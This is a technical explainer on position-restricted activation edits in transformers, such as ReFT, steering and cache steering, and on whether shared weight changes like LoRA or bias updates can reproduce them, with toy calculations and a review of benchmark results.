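# Activation edits at chosen token positions, and when shared weights can reproduce them

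## What is an edit at chosen positions, and what does it mean that weights are shared?

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Most current models use the transformer, an architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to change a trained model's behavior. One can change the weights, which are the numbers fixed by training, the prompt, or the activations, which are the vectors the network computes between prompt and prediction.

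Some methods edit a model's activations at only a few tokens, such as the first or last few of the prompt. A weight change cannot directly target particular tokens, because the network applies the same weights at every token. Whether new weights can still reproduce such an edit matters in practice, because a model with new weights runs on standard software, whereas an edit needs extra code every time the model runs.

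### Three tokens in one layer

If each word is one token, the prompt "The sky is" has three tokens. The model turns each token into a vector and, in the original design, adds a second vector that encodes the token's place in the sequence. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors. The vector at a position after a given layer is the hidden state at that position. We write $h_1, h_2, h_3$ for the three hidden states that enter some layer. The layer has two blocks, attention and a small feed-forward network (the multilayer perceptron, or MLP). The formulas below follow the simplified definitions in *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025).

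At each position $i$ the attention block multiplies the hidden state by three matrices, which gives a query $q_i = W_Q h_i$, a key $k_i = W_K h_i$ and a value $u_i = W_V h_i$. It then scores the query at position $i$ against the key at each position $j$:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} \ \text{ if } j \le i, \qquad s_{ij} = -\infty \ \text{ otherwise,}$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key vector. A softmax (exponentiate each score, then divide by the total) turns the scores into shares $\alpha_{ij}$ that add up to one, and the output of the block at position $i$ is the weighted sum $a_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} u_j$. A score of $-\infty$ becomes a share of zero. The effect is that "The" attends only to itself, "sky" attends to "The" and itself, and "is" attends to all three. This is causal attention: information travels from earlier positions to later ones and never back.

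The layer adds the result to the hidden state, passes the sum through the MLP, and adds again:

$$\bar h_i = h_i + a_i, \qquad h_i' = \bar h_i + W_2 \max(0,\, W_1 \bar h_i + b_1) + b_2 .$$

The running sum at each position is called the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each block takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. After the last layer, an output matrix and another softmax convert the final state at "is" into probabilities for the fourth token.

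"Shared weights" means only that none of the matrices or bias vectors ($b_1$, $b_2$) in these formulas carries a position index. Vaswani and colleagues write that the MLP acts on each position "separately and identically", though every layer has its own MLP. The matrices inside attention are shared in the same way. Elhage and colleagues rewrite an attention block so that only the shares $\alpha_{ij}$ mix vectors across tokens, while the value and output matrices act on each vector by itself. Real models also run several attention blocks side by side and rescale their vectors (layer normalisation), again with the same weights at every position.

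To see what this means for edits, suppose each hidden state in a toy layer is a single number. Let $W_Q$ be zero, so that all permitted scores are equal and attention takes a plain average of the states so far. Let the MLP return $\max(0, x-5)$ for an input $x$.

| States going in | After attention | After the MLP |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 1 | 6, 9, 4 | 7, 13, 4 |
| 6, 5, 1 (3 added at the first position) | 12, 10.5, 5 | 19, 16, 5 |
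| 3, 5, 4 (3 added at the last position) | 6, 9, 8 | 7, 13, 11 |

A change of 3 at the first position alters every output, while the same change at the last position alters only one.

Causal attention also lets models generate text without reprocessing the whole text at each step. No position depends on a later one, so the keys and values of the prompt stay valid as the text grows, and software stores them in a key-value cache. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) describes two phases. In the prefill phase, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and fills the cache. In the decode phase, each step processes only the newest token, appends its key and value to the cache, and computes attention for its query over the whole cache. The model switches from prefill to decode at the prompt boundary, where the prompt ends and generated text begins.

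Unlike the weights, the cache holds a separate entry for every position. These entries are linear projections of hidden states (*InfoFlow KV*, 2026). Editing the hidden state at one prompt token changes the keys and values that later layers compute and cache for that token, and every generated token can attend to them. An edit made once, during prefill, can therefore keep affecting generation without being repeated.

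### The edit as a triple

Representation finetuning, or ReFT, learns edits to hidden states while the model's weights stay frozen. The paper that introduced it, *ReFT* (2024), defines an edit as a triple $\langle \Phi, P, l \rangle$. Here $\Phi$ is a function that takes a hidden state and returns another of the same length, $P \subseteq \{1, \dots, n\}$ is a set of positions in a prompt of $n$ tokens, and $l$ is a layer. As soon as layer $l$ has produced its hidden states, the edit overwrites some of them:

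$$h_i^{(l)} \leftarrow \begin{cases} \Phi\big(h_i^{(l)}\big) & \text{if } i \in P, \\ h_i^{(l)} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The remaining layers then run as usual on the resulting hidden states. The simplest $\Phi$ adds a fixed vector, $\Phi(h) = h + v$, a technique called steering. $P$ can include every position. For example, *ReFT* recasts activation addition, a method that steers with the difference between hidden states from two contrasting prompts, as an edit with $P = \{1, \dots, n\}$. An edit is position-restricted when $P$ leaves some positions out. On "The sky is", $P = \{3\}$ edits only the last token. The code around the model, not the network, checks whether $i \in P$, and it has access to both $i$ and $n$.

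"Prefix" means different things in *ReFT* and in prefix tuning, an older method. In *ReFT*, "prefix" positions are the first $p$ real tokens of the prompt, and "suffix" positions are the last $s$. In prefix tuning, the prefix consists of virtual tokens, which are learned entries placed before the real ones. With a prefix of length one, ReFT edits the hidden state of "The", and the prompt still has three positions. Prefix tuning leaves "The" in place and adds a new entry before it that all three words can attend to.

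### Weight changes, and which edits they can absorb

A static weight change replaces some of the weights before any input arrives, and the network then uses the new ones at every position. Ordinary fine-tuning does this to all the weights at once. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a much cheaper version from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. It freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds:

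$$W = W_0 + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r}, \quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k}, \quad r \ll \min(d, k).$$

In Hu and colleagues' experiments on GPT-3, a rank $r$ of one or two could suffice where the full rank was as high as 12,288. A square matrix of that size has about 151 million entries, while $B$ and $A$ at rank one have 24,576 together. After training, one can store $W_0 + BA$ as a single matrix and run the model at its original speed. LoRA differs from a position-restricted edit because it uses its new weights at every position, whatever their rank. Full fine-tuning does too, and Hu and colleagues point out that LoRA roughly recovers the expressiveness of full fine-tuning when it is applied to all matrices with trained biases and a high enough rank.

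Some edits do fit into the weights exactly. Let $z$ be whatever vector a matrix $W$ receives, and $b$ the bias that follows it. Then

$$(Wz + b) + v = Wz + (b + v),$$
$$M(Wz) = (MW)z .$$

Adding $v$ to every hidden state after a layer is the same as replacing the MLP's output bias $b_2$ with $b_2 + v$ (first line). Applying a linear map $M$ to the output of one matrix is the same as replacing that matrix with its product with $M$ (second line).

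A bias can add the same $v$ for every possible $z$, as in the first line, but a change to $W$ alone cannot, because a matrix sends the zero vector to zero. This explains why two papers seem to disagree. *Why Steering Works* (2026) writes a steering vector as an adjustment to the bias, while *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) maintains that a constant offset cannot go into the weights at all. Both are right, given what each means by a weight. In a model without biases, adding $v$ requires either a new bias or an input coordinate that always equals one, so that the matching column of $W$ acts as a bias. Elhage and colleagues use the second method to avoid biases altogether.

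The second line changes only the output of one matrix. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* uses it to remove a direction. There, $d$ is now a unit vector, $M = I - dd^\top$ deletes the component along $d$, and the new matrix is $W - dd^\top W$. This matrix no longer adds anything along $d$ to the residual stream, but any component along $d$ that is already in the stream remains. *ReFT* calls the residual stream "weightless", so the stream has no matrix of its own that could absorb $M$. Keeping $d$ out of the stream entirely requires the corresponding change to everything that adds to it, starting with the token embeddings.

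Now restrict the edit. Adding $v$ at the positions in $P$ and nowhere else turns $h_i$ into

$$h_i + g(i)\,v, \qquad g(i) = 1 \text{ if } i \in P, \quad g(i) = 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

If $g$ equals one at every position, the edit is equivalent to changing the bias $b_2$. Otherwise, no parameter can store the edit's dependence on position, because neither $b_2$ nor any weight matrix has an index $i$. In the toy layer, raising the output bias by 3 turns 7, 13, 4 into 10, 16, 7. Adding 3 only at the last position gives 7, 13, 7, which no choice of bias can produce.

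Shared weights apply the same function at every position, but that function can return very different results for different inputs. At a position where the matrix receives the input $x_i$, LoRA adds $BAx_i$, which is zero wherever $Ax_i = 0$. Because the weights are shared, *ReFT* concludes that weight-based methods have no notion of time or sequence and so necessarily modify the representation of every token. It is correct that the new weights operate at every token, but they need not change every representation. A network with fixed weights could in principle contain a gate $\gamma(h_i)$, computed from the hidden state, that switches the addition of $v$ on and off. The network cannot look up $i$ or $P$, so it can confine the addition to $P$ only if the hidden states inside $P$ differ from those outside it in some way that weights can detect.

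### Two standards of reproduction

Whether weights can reproduce an edit depends on what must match. The strict standard is a state match, where the reweighted model and the edited model have equal hidden states at every position, from the edited layer onwards. The looser standard is an output match, where the two models only need to give the same next-token probabilities at every step of generation. A state match implies an output match, because the final hidden state determines the probabilities.

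The reverse does not hold, since two models can make the same prediction even when some of their hidden states differ. Suppose the toy layer is the last one in its model. The raised bias gives 10, 16, 7 and the edit gives 7, 13, 7, so the first two states differ. The models still predict the same fourth token, because that prediction uses only the final state at "is", which is 7 in both. But the bias also adds 3 to the fourth token's hidden state, while the edit adds nothing because position 4 is not in $P$. The predictions can therefore differ from the fifth token on, and a full output match fails.

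A claim of reproduction must also specify which inputs it covers. A single prompt on which the two models differ is enough to refute a claim of exact reproduction on all inputs. Approximation on a given set of prompts requires only a small error on those prompts, and weights may achieve it because of some accidental feature of the set, such as every prompt ending with the same token. A proof that exact reproduction is impossible is therefore little evidence against approximation, and a good approximation on a thousand prompts does not show that an exact match exists. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) derives a correspondence between weight updates and activation edits, but states that it is local and first-order and may break when the changes are large. Equal accuracy on a benchmark is even weaker evidence of an exact match, because two models can answer the same share of questions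 correctly while assigning quite different probabilities or getting different questions right.

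## How does ReFT edit the first and last tokens of a prompt, and how well does it work?

A ReFT edit needs a function $\Phi$ to learn and a set $P$ of positions to apply it to. The main method in *ReFT* is LoReFT, short for low-rank linear subspace ReFT. Its function is

$$\Phi(h) = h + R^\top (Wh + b - Rh).$$

Here $h$ has $d$ entries, $R$ and $W$ are $r \times d$ matrices, $b$ has $r$ entries, and the rank $r$ is usually far smaller than $d$. The rows of $R$ are orthonormal, meaning each has length one and is perpendicular to the others. Training adjusts $R$, $W$ and $b$.

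The product $Rh$ gives the coordinates of $h$ along the rows of $R$. LoReFT computes $r$ new coordinates, $Wh + b$, subtracts the old ones, and uses $R^\top$ to turn the difference back into a vector of length $d$. Since $RR^\top$ is the identity matrix,

$$R\,\Phi(h) = Rh + (Wh + b - Rh) = Wh + b .$$

The edited state therefore has exactly the new coordinates along the rows of $R$, and everything perpendicular to those rows stays as it was.

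The formula comes from interpretability research. To test whether a subspace encodes some concept, an experimenter runs the model on a second input, takes its hidden state $s$, and replaces the part of $h$ that lies in the subspace with the same part of $s$, giving $h + R^\top(Rs - Rh)$. If the model's behavior changes as expected for that concept, this is evidence that the subspace encodes it. LoReFT replaces $Rs$ with learned target coordinates, $Wh + b$, so it needs no second input.

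A second method, DiReFT, drops both the subtraction and the requirement that rows be orthonormal:

$$\Phi(h) = h + W_2^\top (W_1 h + b).$$

DiReFT has the same form as a LoRA update but acts directly on a hidden state. To compare it with LoReFT at rank one, let $R = W_2 = (0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0)$, $W = W_1 = (0,\ 0,\ 2)$ and $b = 4$. The target $Wh + b$ is then 8 for any state $h$ whose third entry is 2.

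| State $h$ | Coordinate $Rh$ | After LoReFT | New coordinate | After DiReFT | New coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0, 2) | 3 | (8, 4, 2) | 8 | (9.8, 6.4, 2) | 11 |
| (0, 5, 2) | 4 | (2.4, 8.2, 2) | 8 | (4.8, 11.4, 2) | 12 |

LoReFT sets the coordinate to 8 whatever it was before, while DiReFT adds 8 to it. *HEFT* (2025) prints LoReFT with $W(Rh)$ in place of $Wh$. With that formula, the new coordinate in this example could depend only on the old one, so the third entry of $h$ would have no effect on it.

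With freely trained parameters, however, LoReFT and DiReFT can express the same functions. Collecting terms turns LoReFT into $h + R^\top((W - R)h + b)$, which is a DiReFT edit. In the other direction, we can write any DiReFT matrix $W_2^\top$ as $R^\top T$, where $R$ has orthonormal rows and $T$ is a small square matrix, and then absorb $T$ into the other parameters. So any gap between their scores must come from training. Both edits are also affine (a matrix product plus a constant), which a network layer can easily compute, so the obstacle to reproducing ReFT with shared weights is $P$, the set of positions it edits.

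### Which positions, and at what cost

The prefix and suffix positions that *ReFT* edits together form the set

$$P = \{1, \dots, p\} \cup \{n-s+1, \dots, n\}.$$

With $p = s = 7$, the edit acts at positions 1 to 7 and 94 to 100 of a 100-token prompt, and at positions 1 to 7 and 994 to 1,000 of a 1,000-token prompt. During training, the frozen model predicts each token of a reference answer from the edited prompt, and gradient descent updates only the parameters of $\Phi$ to make that answer more probable.

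Each edited layer has its own parameters. Within a layer, the tied version uses one function at all positions in $P$. The paper defines the untied version as learning a separate function for each position, but its experiments appear to use only two per layer, one for the prefix and one for the suffix. It recommends tying the prefix and suffix because doing so halves the number of parameters, which is true only if the untied version has two functions per layer. DiReFT's reported size is also consistent with two functions per layer. Its best setting used untied rank-16 edits at 22 positions in eight layers. With two functions per layer, that comes to about 2.1 million parameters, or 0.031% of LLaMA-7B, which is the share the paper reports. A function for each position would need eleven times as many.

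If the prompt is shorter than $p + s$, the two ends overlap. A nine-token prompt with $p = s = 7$ would place positions 3 to 7 in both the prefix and the suffix, and the definition of ReFT forbids two edits at one position in the same layer. The paper therefore shrinks both ends:

$$p \leftarrow \min(p, \lfloor n/2 \rfloor), \qquad s \leftarrow \min(s, \lceil n/2 \rceil).$$

For a nine-token prompt, the edit uses four prefix and five suffix positions, so it covers the whole prompt but not the generated text. The untied version skips the functions whose positions no longer exist.

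The compute needed for the edits does not grow with the length of the prompt, because $p + s$ is fixed. At rank 8 and $d = 4{,}096$, the three matrix products in one LoReFT edit take about 98,000 multiplications. Editing fourteen positions in all 32 layers of LLaMA-7B takes 448 edits and 44 million multiplications, less than 1% of what the model needs to process a single token. The edits happen only once, during prefill.

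*ReFT* found that a rank-8 edit at the last prompt token in ten layers added about 0.05 seconds to the time LLaMA-7B took to generate 256 tokens. This delay is small, but a merged LoRA update adds none.

### The 2024 results

The original experiments used models that are now several generations old. They compared ReFT with LoRA, prefix tuning and several other methods that train few parameters. Reasoning scores are average accuracies in percent, and the last row is a win rate.

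| Test and model | LoReFT | DiReFT | LoRA | Prefix tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense, LLaMA-7B | 80.2 | 79.0 | 74.7 | 64.6 |
| Commonsense, LLaMA-13B | 83.3 | 82.2 | 80.5 | 68.4 |
| Arithmetic, LLaMA-7B | 42.6 | 40.6 | 46.9 | 35.0 |
| Arithmetic, LLaMA-13B | 49.6 | 48.0 | 51.1 | 38.8 |
| Instruction following, Llama-2 7B | 85.60 | 84.85 | 81.48 | – |

For commonsense reasoning, *ReFT* trained on about 170,000 examples from eight multiple-choice datasets. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. On LLaMA-7B, LoReFT beat LoRA by an average of 5.5 points, though about a third of that lead comes from HellaSwag, where LoReFT scored 93.1 to LoRA's 78.1. DoRA, a refinement of LoRA, came closer to LoReFT and averaged 78.1 across the eight datasets. On Llama-3 8B, the newest model in the study, LoReFT led LoRA by 5.8 points but DoRA by only 1.4.

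LoReFT did worse than LoRA on arithmetic, where the model was trained on worked solutions to math problems and had to write out its reasoning before the answer (chain of thought). The gap was widest on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, where LLaMA-7B scored 26.0 with LoReFT and 37.5 with LoRA.

In Alpaca-Eval, a test of instruction following, GPT-4 chooses between a model's response and one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. LoReFT won 85.60% of these comparisons, against 81.48% for LoRA and 80.93% for full fine-tuning. It edited activations at the first five and last five prompt positions in four layers. The number of parameters it trained was 0.0039% of the number in the model, and LoRA trained about 32 times as many. With 1,000 training examples, LoReFT still won 81.91%.

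*ReFT* also tested small RoBERTa models on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, editing only prefix positions. LoReFT averaged 84.2 on the smaller model and 88.2 on the larger one, compared with 84.7 and 88.1 for LoRA. These results are weak evidence about edits to causal models. RoBERTa attends in both directions, so an early edit can use information from the whole text, and the classifier takes its input from the first token, which is always edited. In a causal model, the first positions cannot depend on later tokens, and when all prompts open with the same template, the states at those positions are the same for every input.

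*ReFT* suggests that the method did worse on arithmetic because the tasks are harder and the answers are longer, and "greater length necessarily reduces the effect of the intervention". Length plausibly matters, since each new token adds an unedited position that later tokens can attend to. But the paper's other results show that length alone can't be decisive. LoReFT did well on instruction following, where responses are often long too. In a memorization test, a single rank-one edit at the last prompt token made LLaMA-7B reproduce up to 2,048 tokens of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. The model had probably seen the book in training, and recall of random tokens ended at 128, so the edit may have mostly triggered a text the model already held, but it still produced an output longer than most arithmetic solutions. The method may also have done worse on arithmetic because a worked solution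 fails if one number is wrong, whereas a judge of instruction following can forgive small slips.

### Why the comparison with LoRA does not isolate position

LoReFT acts at a few positions and LoRA at all of them, but the difference in their scores can't be attributed to position because the methods differ in other ways too. LoRA updates matrices inside the attention and MLP blocks, while LoReFT edits the residual stream after a whole layer. In the LLaMA-7B experiments, LoRA had about 27 times as many trainable parameters. The methods were also applied to different layers, most clearly in the instruction-following test, where LoReFT edited only four.

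*ReFT* also took the LoRA scores from earlier papers instead of rerunning LoRA under its own training conditions. It chose its own settings using 300 held-out GSM8K training problems, trained for six passes over the data on commonsense and twelve on arithmetic, and averaged three runs. When LoReFT was trained on LLaMA-7B with the same number of passes and steps as the rival methods, it scored 79.5 on commonsense and 39.3 on arithmetic. The longer training therefore does not explain LoReFT's lead on commonsense, but it did make its deficit on arithmetic smaller.

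The choice of $\Phi$ has a large effect of its own. The paper tried several functions on arithmetic with LLaMA-7B and kept the other settings, including the positions, as they were:

| Edit | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| $h + R^\top b$ | 31.3 |
| $h + R^\top(b - Rh)$ | 37.1 |
| $h + R^\top(Wh + b)$ | 42.9 |
| LoReFT | 42.6 |

The first of these adds the same vector to every edited state, so it is ordinary steering with a learned vector. It scores 11 points lower than LoReFT, a gap more than twice as large as the one between LoReFT and LoRA, but it also has half as many parameters. Removing the subtraction from LoReFT made no real difference, which is expected because the two formulas can express the same functions.

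To test whether restricting the positions helps, one would train the same function in the same layers, with the same rank and data, once at $p + s$ positions and once at all positions. The nearest comparison in the paper is with RED, which multiplies each entry of a hidden state by a learned number and adds a learned bias at every position, including generated tokens. With the same number of parameters as LoReFT, RED won 81.69% of the Alpaca-Eval comparisons, nearly four points less than LoReFT. But RED also uses a different function and edits every layer, so this result does not show that restricting the positions helped.

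The paper reports that editing a single position with ReFT, such as only the first or only the last, was always worse than editing several, and that editing too many could hurt by slowing convergence. It searched over equal numbers of prefix and suffix positions, from one each to eleven each on GSM8K. These are observations from tuning, and the paper gives no scores for the individual settings. It also recommends starting with every layer and a low rank, and tying the parameters wherever possible.

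In an appendix, the paper claims that weight-based methods have no notion of time or sequence. It supports this with a 2022 scheme that describes many fine-tuning methods in common terms but has no entry for position, and with existing software that imposes weight-based updates. ReFT software lets a user specify an edit to the first token in early layers and to the last token in later ones, which the weight-based software does not. None of these experiments tested whether weights could learn to behave the same way.

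### Later tests and repairs

Ostermann and colleagues rate ReFT as reliable and general, but their evidence is the 2024 ReFT paper itself. Newer experiments on mathematics are much less favorable. In *Bias-Restrained Prefix Representation Finetuning for Mathematical Reasoning*, Liang, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained several methods on 5,000 examples each and tested five newer models. The table gives their averages over three sets of simpler math problems. BREP is their own method.

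| Model | Untuned | LoReFT | LoRA | BREP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 74.6 | 68.1 | 75.0 | 75.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 84.8 | 76.7 | 85.2 | 87.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 91.4 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 92.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.8 | 85.4 | 92.7 | 93.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.4 | 86.5 | 93.3 | 93.5 |

LoReFT made every model worse than it was without training. LoRA gained little, partly because the models were already strong at these problems, but it did no comparable damage.

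Liang and colleagues looked for the cause by studying RED-type edits. They had an edited model begin a solution and the unedited model finish it. The longer the edited model's opening, the further accuracy fell below that of the unedited model alone. They also found that the learned edits pushed hidden states along the direction that encodes the size of numbers, often far enough to cause addition errors. In their account, the error builds up as the model applies the edit to each generated token.

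This diagnosis and the explanation in *ReFT*, that the edit's effect fades as the answer grows, seem to conflict but concern different edits. RED acts again at each generated token, so its errors can accumulate. LoReFT in its original form edits only prompt tokens, so the diagnosis does not directly explain its losses in the table.

BREP trains on only about the first 64 tokens of each solution, keeps the size of the bias near a target, and edits roughly the first eight tokens of the answer. These tokens come just after the prompt, outside the positions that ReFT's definition allows. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, removing the early cutoff lowered accuracy from 82.8 to 80.4 on GSM8K and from 42.7 to 37.6 on harder problems. It is less clear how many tokens are best to edit. Accuracy was 82.8 with eight tokens, 81.0 with sixteen and 82.6 with thirty-two, which looks more like noise than a sharp optimum.

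Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) keep LoReFT's function but change where it acts. In *Enhancing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Critical Representation Fine-tuning*, they argue that the first and last positions are arbitrary and that the useful ones depend on the input. Their method, CRFT, picks positions separately in each layer. One rule selects positions that attend strongly to themselves, and another selects positions that later ones attend strongly to. Variants of both rules multiply the attention scores by gradients to estimate how much each score affects the output. CRFT learns the edit, but these fixed rules choose the positions.

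On GSM8K, LLaMA-2-7B scored 14.6 without tuning, 29.0 with ReFT at seven prefix and seven suffix positions, and 32.8 with the best version of CRFT. All twelve versions of CRFT beat ReFT, the weakest with 29.6, so the advantage does not depend on choosing the best version. LoRA scored higher than both, with 36.7 at rank 8 and 38.5 at rank 64. Huang and colleagues also tested one of their rules with different numbers of positions. It scored 29.6 with fourteen, 30.3 with twenty and 27.7 with thirty, which fits the earlier advice against editing too many.

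Their most informative control placed the edits at random positions. Accuracy ranged from 24.5 to 28.1 across eleven random seeds and averaged about 26.8. Random positions gave about 12 of the 14 points that ReFT gained over the untuned model. The first and last positions were better than random ones, and the selected positions were better still, but most of the gain did not depend on choosing positions carefully. Part of the gain may come from learning the format of the task.

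A softer way to choose is to let the hidden state decide how strongly the edit acts. *Towards Context-Robust LLMs* (2025) does this with a method named Grft, which multiplies LoReFT's correction by a learned gate:

$$\Phi(h) = h + \mathrm{Gate}(h)\, R^\top (Wh + b - Rh).$$

The hidden state stays almost unchanged where the gate is near zero. Because the gate is computed from the hidden state, it can take different values at two positions only if their hidden states differ.

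Steering research still uses LoReFT for comparison. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), which studies edits confined to the prompt, calls the rank-4 version a competitive baseline on the steering benchmark AxBench.

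## What happens after an edit at the last prompt token?

ReFT's suffix edits always include the last prompt token, whose final hidden state gives the probabilities for the first token of the answer. Suppose the prompt has $n$ tokens, the model has $L$ layers, and an edit changes the hidden state at position $n$ after layer $l$. Earlier positions cannot attend to position $n$, and the first $l$ layers have already run at position $n$. So by the end of prefill, the edit has changed only the hidden states at position $n$ from layer $l$ to layer $L$, and the keys and values that layers $l+1$ to $L$ computed from them.

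### Three routes into the answer

The edit's direct route to the output is the residual stream at position $n$. Layers $l+1$ to $L$ process the edited state, and the result sets the probabilities for the first generated token.

In the cache route, the edit affects later tokens because they can attend to the altered keys and values at position $n$. If the edited and unedited models generate the same first token, its hidden states at position $n+1$ are equal in the two models up to layer $l$. They first differ after layer $l+1$, where the token attends to an altered entry. From layer $l+2$ on, the token's own keys and values differ too, so the edit can affect later tokens through position $n+1$ even if they don't attend to position $n$. An edit after the last layer has no cache route, because no later layer computes keys or values from the edited state.

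In the text route, the edit affects later positions through the sampled tokens. If the edit changes which token the model picks, the new token becomes the next input and changes the states at its position in every layer. The text can then sustain the change without further edits. For example, a model that has begun its answer with "Step 1:" will probably go on to step 2.

One can isolate the cache route by fixing the text, which rules out the text route, and ignoring predictions made at the edited positions, which rules out the direct route. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues did this in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) with activation addition, which edits the start of a text. They added a "weddings" vector near the beginning of existing sentences and measured GPT-2-XL's perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Perplexity fell by 12.5% on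 sentences about weddings and by 0.6% on other sentences. With the other two routes ruled out, the edit must have worked through attention. However, the test used single sentences, which are too short to show how long the influence lasts.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, traced the cache route to particular attention links. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a puzzle through a series of moves and write down the state after each one. One bit of the state depended on the order of the moves. At the token that recorded this bit, they edited the hidden state at layer 12 to encode the opposite value and left the printed token unchanged. In one version of the puzzle, the model applied the next move to the edited value in 80% of cases, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same rank. Blocking one attention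 link in layer 22, from the edited token to the position that predicts the next value, removed 94% of the effect. In a second version, the edit worked in 91% of cases, but blocking the same link removed only 24% of the effect, and blocking four links removed 69%.

The edit's effect also lasted when the model wrote the trace itself. In the second version, each of the next three states followed the edited value about 86% of the time. By then the text route was also contributing to the effect, since each state the model wrote became part of its input.

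### Why the edited token's share of attention shrinks

The token at position $t$ gives position $n$ the attention share

$$\alpha_{tn} = \frac{e^{s_{tn}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{t} e^{s_{tj}}} .$$

Each new token adds a positive term to the denominator. If no two scores differ by more than $c$, the share is at most $e^{c}/t$, so it tends to zero as the text grows. A high score delays the decline but does not prevent it. In the table, the prompt has 100 tokens, and the right-hand column gives the edited token a score 5 higher than every other token's, which multiplies its weight by about 148.

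| Tokens so far ($t$) | Share with equal scores | Share with a lead of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 1.0% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 13% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1.5% |

The share of attention that a later token gives to the edited position directly limits how much of the edit it receives. If an edit changes only the value at position $n$, by a vector $\delta$, then the attention output at position $t$ changes by $\alpha_{tn}\delta$ in the first layer above the edit, where $\alpha_{tn}$ is the share of attention that $t$ gives to $n$. Usually the edit also changes the key, which can raise or lower this share.

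The decline is only a tendency, because attention scores depend on the query, and a token late in the text may still attend strongly to position $n$. Tokens in between can also pass on the edit's effect, and the text route does not depend on position $n$'s share of attention. That route may explain how a single ReFT edit could lead to a long recitation.

### Three procedures called last-token steering

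"Steering at the last token" can mean three things. A boundary edit changes position $n$ once, during prefill. A repeated edit changes position $n$ and then every new token as the model processes it, and the altered keys and values stay in the cache. A moving edit changes only the current last token at each step. It occurs when the software uses no cache, so the model recomputes the whole sequence at each step and the tokens edited earlier return to their unedited states.

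Code that edits the last position of the network's input can produce a repeated edit or a moving one, depending on whether a cache is used. With a cache, each decode step processes only the new token, so the code edits every new token. Without a cache, each step reprocesses the whole sequence and edits only its last position, so the edit moves to the newest token.

The toy layer from earlier shows the difference. It averages the states so far, and its MLP returns $\max(0, x-5)$. The prompt "The sky is" enters the layer with states 3, 5 and 1, and the edit adds 3. Under all three procedures, the model then generates "blue", which enters the layer with state 3 before any edit. The table shows the states when the model has processed all four tokens and is about to predict the fifth.

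| Procedure | States going in | States coming out |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3, 5, 1, 3 | 7, 13, 4, 7 |
| Boundary edit | 3, 5, 4, 3 | 7, 13, 11, 8.5 |
| Repeated edit | 3, 5, 4, 6 | 7, 13, 11, 16 |
| Moving edit | 3, 5, 1, 6 | 7, 13, 4, 14.5 |

When the model predicted "blue", the output state at "is" was 11 under all three procedures. They therefore give the same probabilities for the first generated token, and a benchmark with one-token answers would score them the same. The next prediction depends on the fourth state, which is 8.5, 16 or 14.5, depending on the procedure. Under the boundary edit, the rise from 7 to 8.5 comes entirely from attention to "is". Under the moving edit, the state at "is" has returned to 4, so the first edit can affect the next prediction only through any influence it had on the choice of "blue".

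Papers do not always specify which procedure they use. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) describes adding a vector to "the final token position", which could refer to any of the three procedures. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) is more precise and adds its vector to "all and only token positions after the original prompt". Taken literally, this is a repeated edit that skips the last prompt token, so it cannot change the probabilities of the first generated token.

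Repeating the edit also takes time. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues, 2025) reports about 15 milliseconds per token with a repeated edit and about 10 without one. The paper's method, cache steering, edits the cache once after prefill and was almost as fast as the unedited model.

### Where the known methods act

| Method | Positions edited | Described by |
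|---|---|---|
| Activation addition | The first few prompt tokens | Turner and colleagues |
| Inference-time intervention | Every position | Turner and colleagues |
| Contrastive activation addition | Every token after the prompt | *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* |
| Mean-centred steering | The final token | *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* |
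| Function vectors | The last prompt token, once | Shih and colleagues |
| Cache steering | One prompt token's cached keys and values, once | Belitsky and colleagues |

The first row contradicts *ReFT*, which describes activation addition as an edit at all $n$ positions. The original method pads two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", to the same length and subtracts their hidden states at a chosen layer, which gives one vector per position. It then scales these vectors and adds them to the hidden states of the user's prompt, starting at an alignment position $a$, which Turner and colleagues fixed at 1 in their experiments. If the padded prompts have $k$ tokens and the user's prompt is longer, the edit therefore covers only positions 1 to $k$, and its vector can differ between positions.

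Inference-time intervention adds vectors to the outputs of selected attention heads, which run in parallel within a layer. According to Turner and colleagues, it adds the same vector at every position. A fixed bias after the attention block could reproduce such an edit exactly, whereas the other methods in the table all leave some positions unedited.

Cache steering bypasses the direct route. After the model has processed the prompt, the software adds one vector to the cached keys and another to the cached values at a single position, in every layer. By then the model has already made its prediction at the last prompt token, so editing that token's cache entry would not affect the first generated token. Belitsky and colleagues therefore append a neutral token, such as a newline, to the prompt. The added token attends to the edited entry, and the model predicts the first token of the answer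 from the added token's final state.

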